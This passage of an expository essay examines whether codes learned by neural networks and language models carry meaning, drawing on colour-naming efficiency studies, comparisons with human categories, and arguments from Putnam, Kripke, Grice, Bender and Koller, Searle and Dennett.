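In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, but her meaning M is slightly blurred and gives some probability to neighbouring shades. She chooses a word W, from which a listener infers the colour U. The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M; W), the number of bits that a word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is I(W; U), the number of bits that a word carries about the colour. An efficient vocabulary has the lowest possible value of

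F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

where β is at least 1 and sets the weight of accuracy.

Suppose there are only two shades of red and two of blue, all equally common. When a speaker has one shade in mind, there is a 75% chance that the colour is that shade and a 25% chance that it is the other shade of the same colour. The table compares three vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F when β = 1.03 |
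|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 |

"Red" and "blue" give the lowest value. Separate words for the shades use one more bit and add only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so they would give a lower value only if β were above about 5.3.

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and added data for English. For each language, they looked for the value of β at which it came closest to the theoretical limit. All the languages they evaluated came close, with β averaging 1.03, so accuracy mattered only slightly more than simplicity.

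To test whether almost any sensible way of dividing up colours would do as well, the researchers shifted each language's categories around the range of hues in 39 ways, keeping their arrangement the same. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than all 39 shifted versions. The formula also predicts that categories will have blurred boundaries and that speakers will name some regions of colour inconsistently, and both are true of real languages.

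The formula's one clear error is its prediction that the simplest vocabularies will have a prominent word for yellow. The fit also depends on how often people need to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data. They tested the estimate on languages they had not used to make it, and the fit was noticeably worse when they assumed that all colours come up equally often.

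*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same approach to names for objects and animals. The approach is harder to apply to kinship terms. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that imprecision in a speaker's meaning makes sense for an almost endless range of colours, but it is unclear how to define that imprecision for a small set of relatives.

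### Networks that name colours

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), pairs of networks played a version of Lewis's signalling game with the same 330 colour chips. The speaker saw a target colour and sent one of 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own name. The listener had to pick the target from two chips. In 60 successful games, the networks' vocabularies were about as efficient as human ones and had a similar complexity, from 0.84 to 2.8 bits.

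The training did not reward simplicity, and the networks could have done better with more words. In the games with the most similar colours, the most successful pair of networks used 2.50 bits and got about 95% of rounds right. A vocabulary the researchers made with a clustering program got every round right, but needed at least 5.39 bits.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the vocabularies' simplicity to the speaker's need to choose a single word. When they let the speaker send blends of words during training, the vocabularies became more complex, and with the smoothest blends they became clearly less efficient too. They conclude that efficient colour naming may be a general property of communication with discrete signals and need not depend on human biology.

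Human biology did enter the experiment through the networks' input, which gave each colour as three numbers on a scale designed so that distances match the differences people see. The same scale also determined how efficient a vocabulary was. The networks therefore started with a human arrangement of colours but divided it up in their own way.

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, a listener network had to reconstruct the colour from the message alone, and the vocabularies again came close to the human balance of accuracy and complexity. But two equally efficient vocabularies can put their colour boundaries in different places. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many highly efficient vocabularies do not look much like human ones, and reports that the vocabularies found by Chaabouni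 and colleagues deviate too. Its networks came closer to human categories when they also learned their words from earlier networks. So efficiency alone would not justify translating a network's word as "red".

### Robins, penguins and compression

Colour is a narrow subject with an agreed scale of similarity. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared people with language models on everyday categories such as birds and furniture. They used data on 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

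The researchers took each item's vector from more than 40 models and grouped the vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm. They scored how well the clusters matched human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors at a model's input and 0.55 for those at its best layer. BERT, which is smaller and older than most of the other models, scored 0.60.

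The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close words such as "robin" and "penguin" were to "bird" in each model, then correlated these similarities with people's ratings of how typical each bird was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

They also scored the clusters with a formula that resembles the one for colour words:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster)

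Here I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's cluster, C, gives about the item's identity, X. A low score means few bits and tight clusters. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters the researchers tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that help them reason flexibly.

This conclusion goes further than the test supports. The formula uses distances between a model's vectors, and k-means chooses clusters that make those distances small, so human categories had little chance of scoring better. Suppose four items have the positions 0, 1, 9 and 10. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, which gives an average squared distance of 0.25. If people group 0 with 9 and 1 with 10, even for a good reason, the average is 20.25, though both groupings carry one bit. By contrast, Zaslavsky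 and colleagues measured human colour words on a scale of human perception and found them close to optimal.

The weak match on typicality doesn't depend on this formula, since a later test also found it. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) replaced the vectors with lists of active entries from a sparse autoencoder and measured how much two words' lists overlapped. They found almost no correlation between this overlap and human typicality, mostly using a small version of Google's Gemma. The overlaps followed the model's own similarities more closely than human ones.

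*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) reports that people's associations, definitions and categories formed three distinct networks of concepts, while the networks of the language models Mistral and Llama 3 partly merged. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, the models tended to offer an associated word such as "table".

The evidence on compression is mixed. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) gave language models random colour vocabularies and had them pass these on, with each round learning from the last. The vocabularies became more efficient, as they do in similar experiments with people. Only Gemini 2.0 produced the full range of complexity seen in human vocabularies, while the other models settled on simple ones. This fits the claim that many models compress more than people do, but it does not support the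 idea that human categories are inefficient.

### Reference passed from speaker to speaker

None of these measurements shows what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If his ideas of the two trees were the same, the words would carry no information for him about which tree was which. Yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he explained this by a division of labour in which most speakers rely on the few who can identify the tree.

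Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures from 1970. Somebody first gives a person a name, and others pick it up from one another in a chain. A man who has heard only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to Feynman, although the description fits thousands of people. Kripke added that each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

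Among machine codes, a name in a language model is closest to a human name passed from speaker to speaker, because the text the model learned from contains earlier speakers' uses of the name. The codes for digits and speech sounds have no such history, because the networks formed them directly from pictures and recordings. Othello-GPT's code for "mine" has none either. The made-up word S\* for a particular teapot resembles the start of a chain, in which someone names a thing that is present. DALL-E 2's "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has no known history of use for birds. The agents in naming games copy words from each other, but they can usually see the object, so they don't need to rely on an earlier speaker.

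### Meaning something by an utterance

People also mean things *by* their words. In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that to do this is to intend to produce a belief or some other effect in a hearer, partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. In his example, a photograph would inform a man of his wife's affair whether or not he knew that anyone meant to show it to him, but a drawing would do so only if he realised that someone was trying to tell him something.

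Signals between trained agents come closest to this, since training selects them for their effect on a receiver, but they seem to work more like the photograph. If Paul Revere learned that the wind had blown a second lantern into the belfry, he would stop treating it as a message. A simple trained receiver would respond to a symbol the same way whatever produced it, because the receiver doesn't represent what the sender was trying to do.

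An autoencoder has even less of an analogue, because its decoder processes a code without inferring why the encoder sent it. Language models are harder to judge. A chatbot can describe what a user is trying to say and adjust its answer, so it may have internal states that represent other people's intentions. To meet Grice's condition, it would also need an intention of its own that it wants the user to recognise. Fluent conversation doesn't show that it has one, because training on human conversation would favour the same replies whether or not it did.

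### Standards of correct use

A word can be used wrongly, and it is hard to say what makes a use wrong. Kripke illustrated this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, so that all her past answers fit both operations. We could predict how she will answer 68 + 57, but the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine how she *should* answer.

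The same question arises whenever a trained network gets an input that differs from its training data. Kripke argued that a machine's physical behaviour doesn't settle when it has malfunctioned, because that depends on what its designer intended. This is true of the drinks machine. But with DeepSym's object codes and Othello-GPT's board code, a falling tower or the rules of the game can show that a prediction was wrong. Errors are harder to identify for the category that InfoGAN matched to "seven", because "seven or slanted one" fits its training just as well.

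Human standards for using words correctly are also social. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts that he was wrong instead of replying that he uses the word in his own sense. Agents in a naming game face a simple version of this standard, because a round fails if an agent's word differs from everyone else's. Chatbots also accept corrections, and their training uses people's ratings of their answers. A sceptic can reply that accepting a correction is just another trained response, but someone who explains human rule-following by training and social pressure would struggle to say why that makes chatbots different.

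### The octopus

Language models resemble human speakers in all three respects more than the other systems do, so the dispute over borrowed meaning is sharpest for them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the best-known argument that such models don't learn meaning. In its thought experiment, two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

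O does well at small talk. When A reports having built a coconut catapult, O can reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. O has no idea what to say, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which lies outside language. They argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, because it receives only the expressions, and a learner cannot work out a relation from only one of the two things it connects. In their thought experiment, an octopus, O, learns only from messages it intercepts between two people, then poses as one of them and replies to the other, A. They conclude that A was the one who made sense of O's replies.

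The last step is the weakest. Othello-GPT also received only one side, the lists of moves, but it still formed a code for the board because the board affects which moves come next. Similarly, facts about bears affect what people write about bears. The bear question is also a poor test because O fails only where nobody had discussed such an emergency over the cable, whereas a large language model has processed a great deal of text about bears and weapons and can give sensible advice. But success would not refute Bender and Koller, who could still say that the advice means something only to the person who reads it.

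A recent proof makes part of their claim exact. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how well anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning M from the utterance U without its context C. They divide the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of finding the right one can be no higher than

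p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For example, if an utterance leaves four meanings equally likely, H(M | U) is 2 bits and p cannot exceed 25%. More training data would not help, because the utterance does not contain the missing information.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when it is clear from the situation, so a question that literally reads "have chewing gum?" can mean "do *you* have chewing gum?" The pronoun was left out of about 20% of some 905,000 short utterances. A simple rule that used the pronoun when it was present and otherwise chose "I" was right 85% of the time. The calculated maximum accuracy was about 93%. Classifiers using the internal vectors of six models stayed below that maximum and did not do much better than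 the rule.

This limit on text applies equally to a person who reads the subtitles without watching the programme, and nobody would conclude that this person's words have no meaning. The limit also concerns single utterances, and earlier text in a conversation often supplies some of the missing context. Cheng and Cotterell also acknowledge that they tested only whether a classifier could recover the meaning, not whether the models use it.

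### Two replies to the octopus

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning comes mainly from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts, rather than from reference. The word "unicorn", for example, is meaningful but refers to nothing. Someone has the concept of a postage stamp if they connect it in the right ways with letters, payment and delivery. A language model's internal states may relate to each other in similar ways. Researchers can find out only by examining those states, because knowing that the model was trained on text doesn't settle the question.

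This explains how a model could have something in common with human thought without having seen anything. It doesn't explain as well how the model's states could be about stamps. Newman's objection applies to conceptual roles too. The results on typicality and on the opposite of "chair" also suggest that the roles only partly match human ones.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the view that a language model's words can refer to things. Drawing on Kripke and Putnam, they argue that people can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him or knowing much about him, because they got his name from others who used it for him. The text that a language model learns from is full of such uses. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises the point by saying that the model's inputs are not bare strings, because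 they have histories of referential use. If such a history is enough for a person's words to refer, it may also be enough for a model's.

The doubtful premise is that a language model can take part in the chain as a speaker does. A photocopier also produces the name "Peano", and the copy is about Peano, but the photocopier doesn't refer to him. Kripke's condition would explain why, since a photocopier, unlike a speaker, has no intention to use the name as others do. A language model does much more than copy, because it uses the name in new sentences and distinguishes Peano from people with similar names. The two sides disagree about whether that can take the place of an intention. Putnam himself doubted it. In 1981 he imagined machines that could talk about apples but had no senses, and he thought their link to real apples through their programmers was too weak for reference.

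Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is also about the words a model produces, and a word can refer even if no state inside the model does. Rhee argues that a chain of use doesn't explain which internal organisation lets a model use what it has inherited. Rhee answers that training turns relations between words into stable numerical relations, which gives models at most a "derivative" form of reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière require more, since their two conditions apply to the model's internal states. In 2026, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from the position of internalists, who look for meaning in the speaker's mind instead of in a word's history.

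### Searle on conscious thought

People's words may get their meaning from thoughts, but that leaves the question of what gives thoughts their meaning. Searle argues in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that only a being capable of conscious thought has states with meaning of their own. He starts from the idea that a person always thinks of a thing in some particular way, which he calls *aspectual shape*. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O, for example, can want water without wanting H₂O.

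He then claims that no facts about behaviour or brain cells, described from outside, can fully determine which of the two a person wants, since whatever satisfies one desire satisfies the other. If the thought is conscious, the way it seems to the thinker determines which it is. An unconscious belief is only a state of the brain while it is unconscious, so it can have an aspectual shape only because it could become conscious. A state that could never become conscious has no aspectual shape and therefore no original meaning. On this view, none of the codes in the earlier cases would have original meaning unless the machines were capable of consciousness.

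The weakest premise in Searle's argument is that outside facts can never determine aspectual shape. Othello-GPT is a partial counterexample, because researchers could tell that its code represents a disc as "mine" and not as "black" without asking how the disc seemed to the model. Searle could answer that this case is too easy, because a black disc that is "mine" on one turn is not "mine" on the next, whereas water is always H₂O. But how a system reasons could also distinguish representing something as water from representing it as H₂O, since only some states lead to conclusions about hydrogen and others just lead the system to a tap. Searle would have to show that such differences never fully determine aspectual shape, and he mostly relies on our sense that they don't.

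### Dennett on derived thought

Dennett argues against the idea that human thoughts have a special kind of meaning. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he asks the reader to imagine wanting to survive until the twenty-fifth century in a hibernation capsule. The capsule needs power and protection, so the sleeper builds a robot to carry it. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans, since its builder can't foresee what will happen.

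Believers in original meaning would say that the robot's states have only derived meaning, because the robot exists to serve its builder's purposes. But Dennett points out that Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. On that description, people stand in the same relation to natural selection as the robot does to its builder. Our meaning would then be derived too, and if it is real anyway, being derived doesn't make the robot's meaning unreal.

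The comparison between evolution and a builder is the weakest premise. The sleeper has beliefs and wishes from which the robot's states could borrow meaning, but natural selection has none. Meaning is original as long as it isn't borrowed, so a process without meaning could produce it. Human thoughts would then have original meaning, even though evolution explains them. Dennett can accept this and still deny that they have any deeper kind of meaning. Natural selection did not determine whether a frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing", and he thinks the content of human thoughts is only as definite as their usefulness makes it.

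For learned codes, it matters whether training is more like the sleeper or more like evolution. Training combines gradient descent, which has no beliefs, with a goal chosen by engineers who have them. Animal breeding is similar. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, yet it would be odd to say that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep gets its meaning from the shepherd. So people can choose what selection favors without being the source of meaning for everything it produces. A critic can reply that the dog's ancestors, unlike a network that starts with random weights, already perceived sheep and had their own reasons to care about them.

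### Content that matches no human concept

If a code's content depends on how the system uses it, people may not have a word for it. DeepSym's unit for "larger-than" also covered small cups in the upper position, and Gemma treated "lack" as a synonym for a word used to request short answers. The entries in Bolik and colleagues' study suggest something similar on a larger scale. The researchers added adjectives to nouns and expected, for instance, that a yellow shovel would keep the entries for a shovel and gain some for yellow. Across 200 sequences of such phrases, the changes in active entries differed substantially from the changes in meaning for people. One explanation is that the entries don't correspond to "shovel" and "yellow" at all. Another is that the sparse autoencoder causes the mismatch by dividing up the model's vectors badly.

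Image recognition provides a clearer case. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to pictures that people would hardly notice but that caused a trained network to mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered pictures with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on them. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, though people cannot see them. People had supplied the original categories, but they had no concept of these patterns.

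The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that content could be completely foreign to us. In a 1974 essay on conceptual schemes, he argued that we can recognise something as a language only by translating a good deal of it. If we could translate none of it, we would have no grounds for saying that it had meaning. By the same argument, a machine code that we could not translate at all would be evidence of complicated behaviour but not of content.

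The known examples do not go that far, because researchers can describe them without having a word for them. They can say when DeepSym's unit is active and what it helps to predict, and measure which pixels make up one of Ilyas's patterns. Interventions also provide evidence without a translation, since a researcher can show that changing a state alters the system's success at a task before knowing what to call the state. This weakens Davidson's argument but does not defeat it. To say that a state is wrong rather than just unhelpful, a researcher needs some account of what would make it right. For a code with no counterpart in human thought, that account might be a long list of measurements, with no simpler description that a person could understand.
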